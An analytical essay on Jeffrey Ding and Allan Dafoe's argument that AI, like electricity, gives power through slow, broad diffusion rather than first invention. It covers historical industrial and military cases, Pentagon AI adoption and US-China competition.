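# Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on AI as a slowly spreading general-purpose technology

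## Why might spreading a technology matter more than inventing it?

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe are political scientists who study how new technologies change the balance of power between countries. They argue that some technologies, such as electricity and probably artificial intelligence, have their largest effects slowly, through long and wide use. A country therefore gains more from getting such a technology into use across its economy and armed forces than from inventing it first. Diffusion is the spread of a technology within a country. A country's diffusion capacity, its ability to get a technology adopted widely and used well, can be rather poor even if the country is very good at inventing.

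Ding teaches at George Washington University. He wrote his doctorate at Oxford while working at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe helped to build. Their joint article, "Engines of Power" (2023), is about military power, while the claims about economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) are Ding's alone. He had already made the core of the economic argument in his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), which studied three industrial revolutions. Britain rose during the first, in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The United States overtook Britain during the second, between 1870 and 1914. Japan challenged the United States during the third, the computer revolution of the late twentieth century, and failed. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he studied these cases for lessons about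 present rivalry over AI and found that they did not fit the standard account.

### Why the payoff comes late

Both works are based on the economic concept of a general-purpose technology. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Such a technology has three traits, each of which delays its benefits: it keeps improving, it can be used in most sectors of the economy, and it needs matching changes in other technologies.

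Early versions of a technology tend to be expensive and unreliable, so a sensible factory owner doesn't adopt them. It may take years of refinement before the technology is better than what most firms already own.

A technology used in many industries can add more to national output than one that transforms a single industry, but the gain takes longer to arrive. Suppose an industry that makes 5% of a country's output doubles its production with the same workers and machines. National output rises by 5%, which helps but will not carry the country past its rivals. A technology that raises output by only 20%, but in industries making up 80% of the economy, adds 16%. To get that larger gain, though, the country has to wait for hundreds of separate trades to work out how to use the technology.

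Factories had to change before they gained much from electricity. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor, but kept the same belts and shafts, gained little. The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor, which took new machines, new buildings and people who understood both. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, dates the electrical generator to 1871 and the wide electrification of American industry to decades later. Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and the American productivity boom arrived in the following decade.

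### The rival theory

Scholars of international politics have mostly explained the rise of great powers through leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century or consumer electronics in the twentieth. Wellisz credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with making the theory popular. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, wrote that great powers reached the top through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". According to the theory, the first country to innovate in a sector earns monopoly profits until imitators catch up, and these profits drive its rise.

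Ding first disagrees with this account about when the gains arrive. Leading-sector theorists expect them soon after the breakthrough, while the new industry is growing fastest and has few competitors. Ding expects little effect on the whole economy for decades, and then a surge.

Leading-sector theorists think the years around a technology's invention are decisive, because that is when a monopoly is possible. Ding looks instead to the long period of adoption, when several countries have access to much the same technology and some put it to use faster than others. A country can therefore gain an advantage over its rivals even if one of them invented the technology first.

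If a few industries drive a country's rise, its productivity gains should be concentrated in those industries and closely related ones, whereas if Ding is right, the gains should appear across many ordinary industries at once.

The last disagreement is over institutions. A government trying to keep a monopoly on innovation would want top laboratories, elite scientists, close ties to the firms in key industries and a way to stop secrets leaking abroad. A government trying to spread a general-purpose technology would want a very large number of people who can make it work in workplaces such as breweries and railway yards.

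Historians can test these two theories by looking at when productivity rose and in which industries. The theories may not conflict, because a country that leads in inventing a technology may well be the first to spread it too. The useful cases are therefore those in which one country led in inventing a technology and another led in spreading it.

### Ordinary engineers

Ding gives most weight to skill infrastructure, his term for the schools, training programmes and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. He thinks it solves two problems.

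Spreading a technology takes coordination between sectors, because the firms that make it and the firms that might use it tend to wait for each other. A machine-tool builder will not design a better lathe for bicycle makers until he knows what they need and that enough of them will buy it, and the bicycle makers will not redesign their product around a lathe that nobody sells. Engineers with common training help break this deadlock because they share methods, measurements and a vocabulary, move between industries, and apply what worked in one trade to the next. Their professional associations also help by connecting people who would otherwise never meet.

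The other problem is the supply of engineers. A few brilliant inventors can found an industry, but installing and adapting its products in ten thousand workshops takes many competent engineers. No single firm has much reason to pay for their training, since a trained engineer can leave for a competitor. Schools and associations spread the cost. In the thesis, Ding deliberately describes the shortage of the late nineteenth century as one of "average mechanical engineers".

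Parts of this argument predate Ding, as Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable on his book. The political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point to the economist Albert Hirschman, who favoured investment in industries with many suppliers and customers because improvements there would spill over. The historian Victor Seow is reminded of David Edgerton, who complained that histories of technology focus on invention and neglect use. Wei and Solingen see Ding's new contribution as the framework that ties diffusion to engineering skills.

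### Germany's dyes and America's machine tools

The Second Industrial Revolution is the main test, because Germany and the United States had such different strengths. The United States took the lead in productivity even though Germany was strong in chemistry. In 1913 Germany made over 85% of the world's dyestuffs, the product of the most science-based industry of the age, and scholars have long treated its chemical firms as a model case of a leading sector driving a nation's rise.

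Ding's explanation begins with machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal. American manufacturers used them to make interchangeable parts, so uniform that any trigger would fit any rifle without a craftsman filing it down. The method spread from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Ding measures its reach by counting workers in the American industries that could use machine tools. Their number rose nearly sixteenfold, from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910, while the country's population grew about fourfold.

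The figure is good evidence of breadth, but it counts "potential" users, meaning people in trades where machine tools had a use, whether or not their workshops had bought any. It also doesn't show by itself that Germany or Britain lagged, which would require a comparison across countries. Seow asks more generally what counts as successful uptake, and by whose measure.

Even in chemistry, Germany's lead was narrower than the dye figures imply. As Wei and Solingen summarise the book, Germany had the star scientists and inventors, while the Americans applied basic chemical processes on a large scale across many industries. A country that trails in discovery and invention can therefore still make more use of a science than the country that leads.

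The dye example alone does not refute leading-sector theory. Steel and motor vehicles were also among the leading sectors of the period, and the United States was very strong in both, so a defender could say that the Americans won by dominating the right industries. One problem is that the theory's supporters have never agreed on which industries those are, and Ding's thesis includes a table of their conflicting lists. The timing and spread of American growth are better evidence against the theory. Ding finds gradual gains across many industries that used machine tools, whereas leading-sector theory would predict an early burst of growth from a few new industries.

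Ding credits interchangeable-parts manufacture, rather than electricity, for the American rise before 1914. Electricity is the textbook general-purpose technology, and in 1912 American electricity output per head was more than double Germany's. But he argues that electrification came too late to explain the rise, since most of its effect on factory productivity lay ahead. This is consistent with his theory that general-purpose technologies take decades to raise productivity, though it means his main case rests on a technology few readers would have named beforehand.

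Ding also considers two explanations besides leading sectors and diffusion. Countries under military threat may push harder to master new technology, or some forms of capitalism may suit radical innovation better than others. David Kang, another of the roundtable's reviewers, notes that Ding compares both with his own theory in each historical case. Kang thinks Ding pays too little attention to population and culture, an objection that is strongest for Japan.

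### Britain before, Japan after

Although cotton boomed after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in British productivity, industrial production and income per head, as Wellisz reports from the book. This weakens the leading-sector explanation of Britain's earlier rise. Ding attributes more to the mechanisation of many industries and the spread of the factory system. On skills, he argues that British associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Ding is asking what technology contributed to Britain's rise and how, and a full account of that rise would also have to deal with coal, trade and empire.

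Japan is the more telling case because its strength in invention was not matched by diffusion. By the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other important industries, so leading-sector theory predicted that Japan would overtake the United States. Its income per head peaked at around 85% of the American level in the early 1990s and then fell back. Ding argues that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, while in Japan they did too little to change services, where much of the potential gain lay. Wei and Solingen regard this as strong support for his mechanism, since Japan had the supposed cause of a power transition, which the book defines as one great power overtaking another in economic productivity and size, but no transition followed. Kang is less persuaded. He points to Japan's much smaller population and to its economic growth of only 0.97%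 a year between 1990 and 2019, which he blames on an unwillingness to reform. His explanation and Ding's may both be partly right, and we can't tell from a single case how much each factor mattered, but the leading-sector prediction was wrong under either explanation.

### A test beyond the great powers

Three revolutions and a handful of countries are a small sample, and a historian selecting evidence from them already knows who won. For the book, Ding added a statistical chapter that was not in his thesis. It covers a broader set of countries, most of which were never candidates for great-power status, and examines whether those with stronger software engineering skill infrastructure also used computers more widely. The results favour the theory. Drezner, who sharply criticises other aspects of the book, accepts that its quantitative evidence strengthens the case.

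Ding argues that skills lead to diffusion, diffusion to productivity, and productivity to a change in the ranking of great powers. Comparing software training with computer use tests only the first step, and the later steps still depend on the historical cases. Universities also open computing departments partly because local firms already have computers and want people to run them, so some of the association probably comes from computer use leading to training.

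*Cross-Country Technology Diffusion*, a separate study, found something similar for an earlier period. It used imports of computer equipment between 1970 and 1990 to measure how readily a large sample of countries adopted computers. Adoption was higher in countries with more human capital (the education and skills of the workforce), openness to trade in manufactures with rich countries, high investment, secure property rights and a small farm sector. This only partly supports Ding's argument, because human capital is a much broader measure than the supply of software engineers, and skills were one influence among several.

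### The problem of hindsight

Wei and Solingen raise a more basic objection. Ding says that good skill infrastructure causes a technology to spread, but he does not say exactly which arrangements are good. If we can recognise them only because the technology spread, the explanation is circular. Britain's institutions would explain why it mechanised, but its mechanisation would be the only evidence that they were the right ones. Wei and Solingen would like Ding to set out the mechanisms in advance, such as how a country gets its schools to reform the curriculum, attracts and keeps skilled teachers, and gets universities and industry to work together.

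In his reply, Ding agrees that he does not specify the precise arrangements, and he notes that their form has changed from one historical case to the next. In the First Industrial Revolution, mechanics' institutes held evening lectures for working men. By the third, the form was the computer science degree. He argues that these arrangements all served the same function of broadening and systematising the engineering knowledge that a particular technology needs to spread.

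This is reasonable as history, since we wouldn't expect a night school for mechanics to do for software what it did for iron machinery. It is weaker as an answer to the charge of circularity, because a function defined by its contribution to diffusion is hard to observe before the diffusion has happened. The choice of technologies raises a similar doubt. Ding's thesis listed iron, the steam engine and the factory system as candidates for the general-purpose technology of Britain's rise, but it also listed steam power as a candidate leading sector. Drezner objects that the theory is useful only in retrospect unless general-purpose technologies can be identified beforehand. Ding responds by citing the economist Sergio Petralia, who scores a technology by how many different classes of patent use its vocabulary, a measure that can at least be taken early.

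On skills, Ding has so far offered a conjecture that decentralised systems of science and education may respond faster when the demand for engineers shifts. They may also be better at supporting policies whose benefits are spread too thinly for any industry to lobby for them. He presents this as a question for further research, but it can be tested. The cross-country test also partly avoids circular reasoning, because it measures software engineering skills and computer use separately. However, by the time he ran it, everybody already knew which skill was essential to computing.

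## How did electricity change military power, and what does that suggest about AI?

While Ding's book is about economic power, *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) uses the history of electricity to study how a technology affects military power. Electricity changed armies and navies between the 1870s and the 1940s. Scholars of military innovation had mostly studied single weapons, such as the aircraft carrier and the nuclear bomb. In a 2021 draft of the paper, Ding and Dafoe mention a review of sixty military innovations that leaves out electricity.

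### How the effects reach the battlefield

Ding and Dafoe compare the branches and units of an armed force to industries in an economy. Each has to find its own uses for a general-purpose technology and adapt its equipment and habits. They call the overall effect a general-purpose military transformation.

They expect this effect to be broad. Nuclear fission gave armed forces an overwhelming weapon and few other uses, whereas a computer can help aim a gun, break a cipher and track spare parts. Most of these improvements are small, but they add up. They are also very hard to predict, because the value of each depends on other inventions and on how military units reorganise.

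Some of the effect is indirect, because a technology that makes civilian factories more productive also lets them make more weapons in a war. Ding and Dafoe cite the political scientist Michael Beckley, who examined hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively.

The delay has much the same causes as in the civilian economy. A navy that buys radios still has to train operators, write new procedures and decide who may give orders by radio.

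Ding and Dafoe then hypothesize that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology when their armed forces can draw on a strong industrial base, meaning civilian firms, skilled workers and infrastructure. An armed force's budget, traditions and tactical needs may explain whether it adopts one particular weapon, but its access to a strong industrial base affects every military use of a general-purpose technology at once. Most of the technology's development happens outside the armed forces because civilians have far more uses for it than soldiers do. Nuclear weapons are different, since a country can maintain a good arsenal without a large civilian nuclear industry.

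### The levelling debate

Other scholars expect general-purpose technologies to narrow the gaps between armed forces, an effect they call levelling. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, expects weaker countries to acquire these technologies quickly because private firms develop them and the fixed costs are fairly low. He contrasts them with prestige projects such as space programmes, which need large public budgets.

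Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies a similar argument to AI, but he says the outcome depends on how close military AI stays to commercial AI. If it stays close, many countries will be able to copy it, and the first to adopt it will not stay ahead for long. Railways worked this way in the nineteenth century. Merchants wanted fast shipping, so dense networks appeared around the world and no army could keep a lasting lead in them. But the most important military uses of AI, such as software that coordinates an entire battle, may have no civilian equivalent. Rivals would then have to steal the technology or repeat the research, and early adopters would keep their advantage.

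Horowitz cautions that AI could help "the rich get richer" if training powerful algorithms becomes too expensive for all but the wealthiest companies and countries.

Ding and Dafoe argue that acquiring a technology is only a small part of adopting it. An army that buys one electrical generator, for example, has not electrified. If the strongest military powers also have the strongest civilian industries in a technology, that technology will reinforce the existing balance of power.

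Horowitz's view is closer to Ding and Dafoe's than this suggests. He also thinks that using a technology matters more than possessing it, and his example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but wanted its planes mainly as spotters for battleships, while the Americans and Japanese turned it into a floating airfield. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he said that general-purpose technologies affect national power both directly and through the economic returns that pay for armed forces, which is very close to Ding and Dafoe's position. They still disagree about what countries that lag behind will lack. Commercial AI should help those countries catch up if they mainly lack algorithms, but free copies won't help them much if they lack engineers and organisations able to use the algorithms.

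### Death rays and searchlights

Early forecasts of electrical warfare were mostly about weapons. One publication in 1889 imagined engines that would give enemy troops electric shocks, and another in 1896 predicted rays of destruction. In 1911 the magazine *Technical World* predicted that in the wars of 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores and guns would be as obsolete as the bow and arrow. According to the 2021 draft, the British Air Ministry heard rumours of a German death ray in the 1930s and asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to investigate. He thought such a weapon unlikely and suggested working on ways to detect aircraft by radio, which became radar.

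The actual military uses of electricity were less dramatic. Searchlights protected harbours and forts from surprise attacks at night. Radio let admirals coordinate ships that were out of sight of each other. Each gun crew on a warship had previously fired on its own, but electricity let a central director aim all of the ship's heavy guns and fire them together with a single trigger. By 1914 about half of the British battle fleet had this system.

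Even experts failed to foresee much of this. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Within fifteen years British radio intelligence was tracking German submarines, and one naval historian has called that intelligence the most important single factor in the submarines' defeat.

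Electricity's indirect effect on military power, through factory production, is harder to establish. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Electricity certainly helped, and in 1917 and 1918 the American government restricted civilian use of it in important industrial centres so that war factories had enough. But these factories also had new assembly methods, more workers and nearly unlimited orders. For the Second World War, Ding and Dafoe quote a 46% rise in American energy use between 1939 and 1944, but that figure covers all fuels as well as electricity. They show that mass production won wars and that it needed electricity, but not how much of the extra output came from electrification.

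Ding and Dafoe's evidence of delay is stronger. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had its first wireless sets in 1900 and still had only a patchy worldwide network in 1914. The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938, though that date somewhat exaggerates the delay because no air forces existed in 1888.

The United States Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to make it a full part of its operations. A captain at sea had been master of his ship, and senior officers saw that radio would let superiors on land give him orders. This was a bigger obstacle than the equipment.

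### Soldiers who could earn more as civilians

If Ding and Dafoe are right about the industrial base, armed forces should have struggled to electrify on their own, and the American army did. Before the First World War, it paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army also housed and fed its men, so the real difference was smaller, but Fiske complained that the navy kept losing its best electricians to colleges and companies.

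The army also had to follow civilian industry on technical standards. Until 1898 it preferred direct current for its electrical projects, although civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Running separate power systems for its coastal forts became expensive, and the army, by then a customer of an industry it could not direct, eventually adopted the civilian standard.

Ding and Dafoe examined the files of more than eight thousand men who appealed against conscription at a tribunal in Middlesex, England, between 1916 and 1918. Among those who argued that they were more useful in their civilian jobs, electrical workers made up a far larger share than men in chemicals, steel or submarine building. This fits the idea that the army and industry were competing for the same people, but the share may also have been high because Middlesex had many electrical workers.

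### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether the industrial base explains who gains. Both were great powers in 1914, but Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

At the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their radio messages properly, so German commanders could read their marching orders. These weaknesses helped the Germans destroy a Russian army and take about 100,000 prisoners. Britain, by contrast, could staff its signals intelligence with some of its best scientists and electrical engineers.

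The Russian army paid for electrical research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic manufacturers. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877, and Russian forces jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign suppliers for important parts, such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off these imports, Russian industry could not replace them.

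Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its armed forces may have been worse at adopting anything new. Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test these explanations. Submarines appeared in the same period and were just as disruptive, but they had almost no civilian uses and needed only a small group of specialists. If Russia's problem was poverty or a conservative military culture, it should have done badly with submarines too.

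Russia did fairly well with submarines in the First World War. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and in 1912 launched the world's first submarine minelayer. In the Baltic, its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 there over the whole war. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships. Ding and Dafoe conclude that the gap between Russia and Britain was smaller in submarines than in military electrification.

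The comparison is clever, but it is weak evidence. Eight and 15 are small numbers that cover different periods, and they are hard to interpret unless we know how many boats each navy had in the Baltic and how many targets they found. Submarines also ran on electric batteries under water, so they were partly an application of electricity, the technology they are being compared with. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote that Russia depended on Germany for diesel-electric engines. That dependence probably held Russian submarines back, which makes their record more impressive, but it also means that the two technologies were not independent.

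The submarine evidence makes it unlikely that the Russian armed forces were simply incapable of innovation, but it doesn't rule out general poverty as the explanation. A poor country can put its few good engineers into 18 submarines, but not into every regiment, fort and warship. Poverty could therefore have produced the pattern that Ding and Dafoe found, with good submarines and bad army communications, even if Russia's electrical industry had been no weaker than the rest of its economy.

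In the 2021 draft, Ding and Dafoe propose that the industrial base matters even among developed countries. Comparing Britain with Germany would have tested this better, since both were rich and had strong engineering traditions.

### From electricity to AI

Ding and Dafoe think policymakers and scholars pay too much attention to autonomous weapons, and that AI will matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and support for commanders' decisions. They expect armed forces to need star researchers less than a wide pool of engineers who can adapt general models to particular jobs. They also argue that AI could reinforce the existing balance of power if today's leading military powers have closer ties to a strong civilian AI industry than their challengers do. They again give Russia, whose civilian AI sector is far behind, as their example of a country likely to lose out.

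Ding and Dafoe also suggest that the process could last until around the 2050s. American industry did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, about 40 years after the main inventions of around 1880. The breakthroughs in deep learning, the method behind most current AI, came in the early 2010s, so a similar delay would end in the early 2050s.

This calculation depends heavily on the choice of dates. The 40-year delay is for American factories. Ding and Dafoe say that military electrification was not complete until the Second World War, about 60 years after 1880. A delay that long would put the equivalent point for AI in the 2070s. But they also cite evidence that productivity gains have come sooner with successive general-purpose technologies.

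Large effects can also come well before a transformation is complete. The British fleet received its first wireless sets in 1900, and by 1918 radio intelligence was helping to defeat German submarines. Ding and Dafoe criticise other analysts for expecting AI to transform military power within ten to twenty years, but their own history includes a use of electricity that became decisive within 18 years.

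War can shorten the delay. Fiske proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, and the United States formed one eight years later, when it went to war with Spain. The First World War, together with acts of Congress and presidential orders, finally forced the American navy to rely on radio. Rivalry seems to have a similar effect in peacetime. *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), which covers two centuries, found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. Even with two world wars to speed it up, electricity took some 60 years to spread through the armed forces.

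Ding and Dafoe warn that AI may not follow the same course, because some AI systems can act autonomously and because military competition has changed since the nineteenth century. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI system may be able to do some of the work of fitting itself into an organisation. If so, both the long delay and the need for many engineers would shrink.

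### Three million accounts

The American armed forces provide an early test. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models, mainly for office work. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports an official's estimate that about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI at the start of 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million had used the platform.

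Some of the publicity makes the Pentagon's adoption of AI sound more complete than it is. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, noted in June that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI. The percentage is large because the number grew to 1.5 million from only 80,000. Officials' counts also disagree. The weekly figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) is higher than the total in Harper's article from a day earlier.

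By September the Pentagon was offering ChatGPT and Grok to all 3 million of its military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). About 500,000 people, or one in six, used generative AI nearly every day. These figures measure access and use, but not how many units have changed the way they work.

Officials like to give the example of writing reports to Congress. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying that AI could draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. His figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Even if they are accurate, the department is producing the same report faster, like the factory owner who bought an electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts.

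The Pentagon appears to recognise the problem. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that helps units such as the 82nd Airborne Division change their workflows. Ding and Dafoe would expect the Pentagon to need such a team, because reorganising takes longer than giving people accounts.

Project Maven, an older case, was a programme to automate the analysis of drone video when Horowitz wrote about it in 2018. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people used its successor, the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official whom Harper cited. This growth fits the prediction that AI will spread widely through intelligence and other support work. It doesn't show that such work matters more than weapons, because a weapon with very few users can still decide a battle.

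The evidence for dependence on civilian industry is better. The department's earlier models, which one official called "homebrew", came from places like the Air Force Research Laboratory. It now relies on models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, much as the army once gave up its own electrical standard. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that the department did not have enough computing capacity, and he wanted to use smaller models where they were good enough. Horowitz had worried mostly about the cost of training algorithms, and expected that running them would take far less computing power. With hundreds of thousands of daily users, running them has become expensive too, which gives rich countries another advantage.

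The Pentagon has been short of AI skills for some time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government, has criticised inconsistencies in the department's plans for its AI workforce. It also cites a national commission that in 2021 called the department's shortage of AI talent one of the greatest obstacles to being ready for AI by 2025. GenAI.mil still reached more than a million people, probably because using a chatbot takes little training, much less than adapting a model to logistics or targeting.

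So far, adoption has been far quicker than it was for radio. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the Pentagon's GenAI.mil in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), and it arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). But a chatbot that drafts reports doesn't threaten anyone's command, and Horowitz expects more resistance when AI changes which jobs carry status. He points to the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself, which the American military declined to develop further. Changes in whom the armed forces recruit and promote, and in which aircraft and ships they buy, would be better evidence of a military transformation than the number of people with an account.

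## Is the United States or China better placed to spread AI, and is there a race to win?

*Winning the AI Race*, the Trump administration's July 2025 national AI strategy, argues that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. American Global Strategies (2026), a consulting firm, quotes this passage with approval. In a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), Doug Burgum, a member of Trump's cabinet, said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

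### The case for racing

This language has a serious argument behind it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. On this view, the first country to build it could have the system improve itself, pull far ahead before anyone caught up, and then break its rivals' codes or shut down their power grids. Believers call this a decisive strategic advantage. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, sets out the argument in Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, though he thinks it is wrong. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the argument shaped American policy under President Biden, when officials tried to slow China by cutting off its supply of advanced chips.

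Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, calls people who expect AGI soon "sprinters" and accepts that if they are right, the United States should go all-out to get it. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* makes a milder case for first-mover advantage that doesn't depend on an all-powerful machine. It argues that if catching up with the leader is hard, a country should concentrate on protecting the inputs and know-how that let its advances compound. On this view, the leader's advantage can grow with time, especially if AI speeds up AI research.

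### A marathon with no finish line

Ding thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong kind of race. In South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), a January interview, he contrasts the "innovation sprint" that many American security officials have in mind with a "diffusion marathon", in which each country spreads AI through its economy over decades. He made the same case in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), which proposes a national strategy for adopting AI.

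His main reason is that no country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. He also told ECIPE about a 2015 cross-national study, which found that new technologies were spreading faster between leading firms in different countries, while the gap between those firms and the rest of their own economies had widened. If so, an idea may now reach a big company abroad before it reaches a small one nearby.

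Ding still sees the two countries as rivals, but in spreading AI. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, he writes that the United States is well positioned to win the "AI diffusion race". Both countries can get richer, since an American hospital that uses AI well doesn't stop a Chinese hospital from doing the same, but only one can lead in productivity and economic size. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between the two countries, including races to innovate, to get AI into the economy and to get it into national security organisations.

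Ding also told the senators that his testimony was mostly about economic growth, and that innovation might rightly come first in questions of prestige, military power or control over supply chains. Someone who fears that a rival will gain a sudden military advantage could therefore accept all of Ding's economic history and still want to race.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is strong at innovation but weak at diffusion. His historical example is the Soviet Union. Western observers overestimated its scientific and technological strength after the Second World War because they looked mainly at its innovations, and he thinks they are making the same mistake about China.

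To measure the deficit, he took indicators from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization, and sorted them into two groups. The innovation group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The diffusion group included indicators such as the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged both countries' world rankings in each group. China averaged 13.8 on innovation, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, against 26.9 for the United States.

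These figures are averages of ranks, so they don't measure how far apart the countries are in practice, and another researcher might have sorted some indicators differently. The United States also ranks lower on diffusion than on innovation, by 15 places compared with China's 33.

Ding also gives more concrete evidence. Companies usually need cloud computing to run AI, and in 2018 American firms had an average cloud adoption rate of over 85%, more than double the Chinese rate. Chinese businesses had also been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. To compare skills, Ding counted universities that employed at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference. He set the bar low because he wanted to know how many places could train competent engineers. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 159 such universities and China had 29. The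 United States also had more than twice as many AI papers written jointly by academics and people in industry.

China has spread some technologies very fast, including high-speed rail and mobile payments. Ding told The Wire China that the state can order the building of railways and absorb the losses, and that cheap consumer apps spread easily where few people have credit cards. A factory, by contrast, has to expect a profit before it buys expensive software. He adds that firms in richer countries have more money to spend on software. This is sensible, but it makes the deficit harder to interpret. If Chinese firms adopt less because they are poorer, the deficit should shrink as China grows richer, whatever happens to its schools. Japan's failed challenge suggests that wealth alone isn't enough, though it doesn't show how much of China's deficit is due to skills.

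All these figures describe China before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so we should read them as history. China's overall place in the index rose from 14th in 2020 to 11th in WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024), although WIPO warns that changes in data and method affect comparisons between years. Ding's 2023 statement to the Senate that China trailed its competitors in large language models by "years, not months" has aged badly. Kyle Chan's testimony to a House committee in April 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), put the lag at several months or more. This doesn't refute the diffusion deficit, because Ding's statement was about innovation, but it should make us less confident in old estimates of Chinese weakness.

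Ding has kept to his view. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (December 2025) summed up his position as "less about innovation than implementation". In mid-2026 he told UBS, the Swiss bank, that the United States had "a much larger margin to fail" and that it would be very surprising if China came out ahead. But he has become much more critical of American policy. The Trump administration's plan identifies slow adoption as the main bottleneck, but Ding told the South China Morning Post that this was like "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out". He thinks the administration has done far more harm than good to the country's ability to spread AI over the coming decades.

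### "AI Plus"

It is now hard to maintain Ding's 2024 complaint that Chinese leaders had learned the wrong lessons from past industrial revolutions and were preoccupied with innovation. China's "AI Plus" initiative of 2025 aims to get AI into manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services. Graylin describes adoption targets of 70% and later 90%. Chen and Rithmire, two Harvard researchers, call the Chinese strategy "diffusion-forward" in the title of a working paper. On the Brookings podcast, Chan described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously as a tool for the whole economy and care less about being the first to build a general intelligence.

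Chan thinks this is partly out of necessity. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and much less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

A government can have a policy of diffusing AI without having the capacity to do it. Ding thinks a general-purpose technology changes too quickly for a central government to plan its use, and that the people closest to the work make better choices. Percentage targets also give managers a reason to exaggerate what they have done. Ding complained to ECIPE that Chinese hospitals had announced, as "a publicity stunt", that they had adopted DeepSeek, a Chinese model. American firms exaggerate too, and he considers surveys in which 90% of businesses say they use AI close to meaningless.

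### Who is using AI more?

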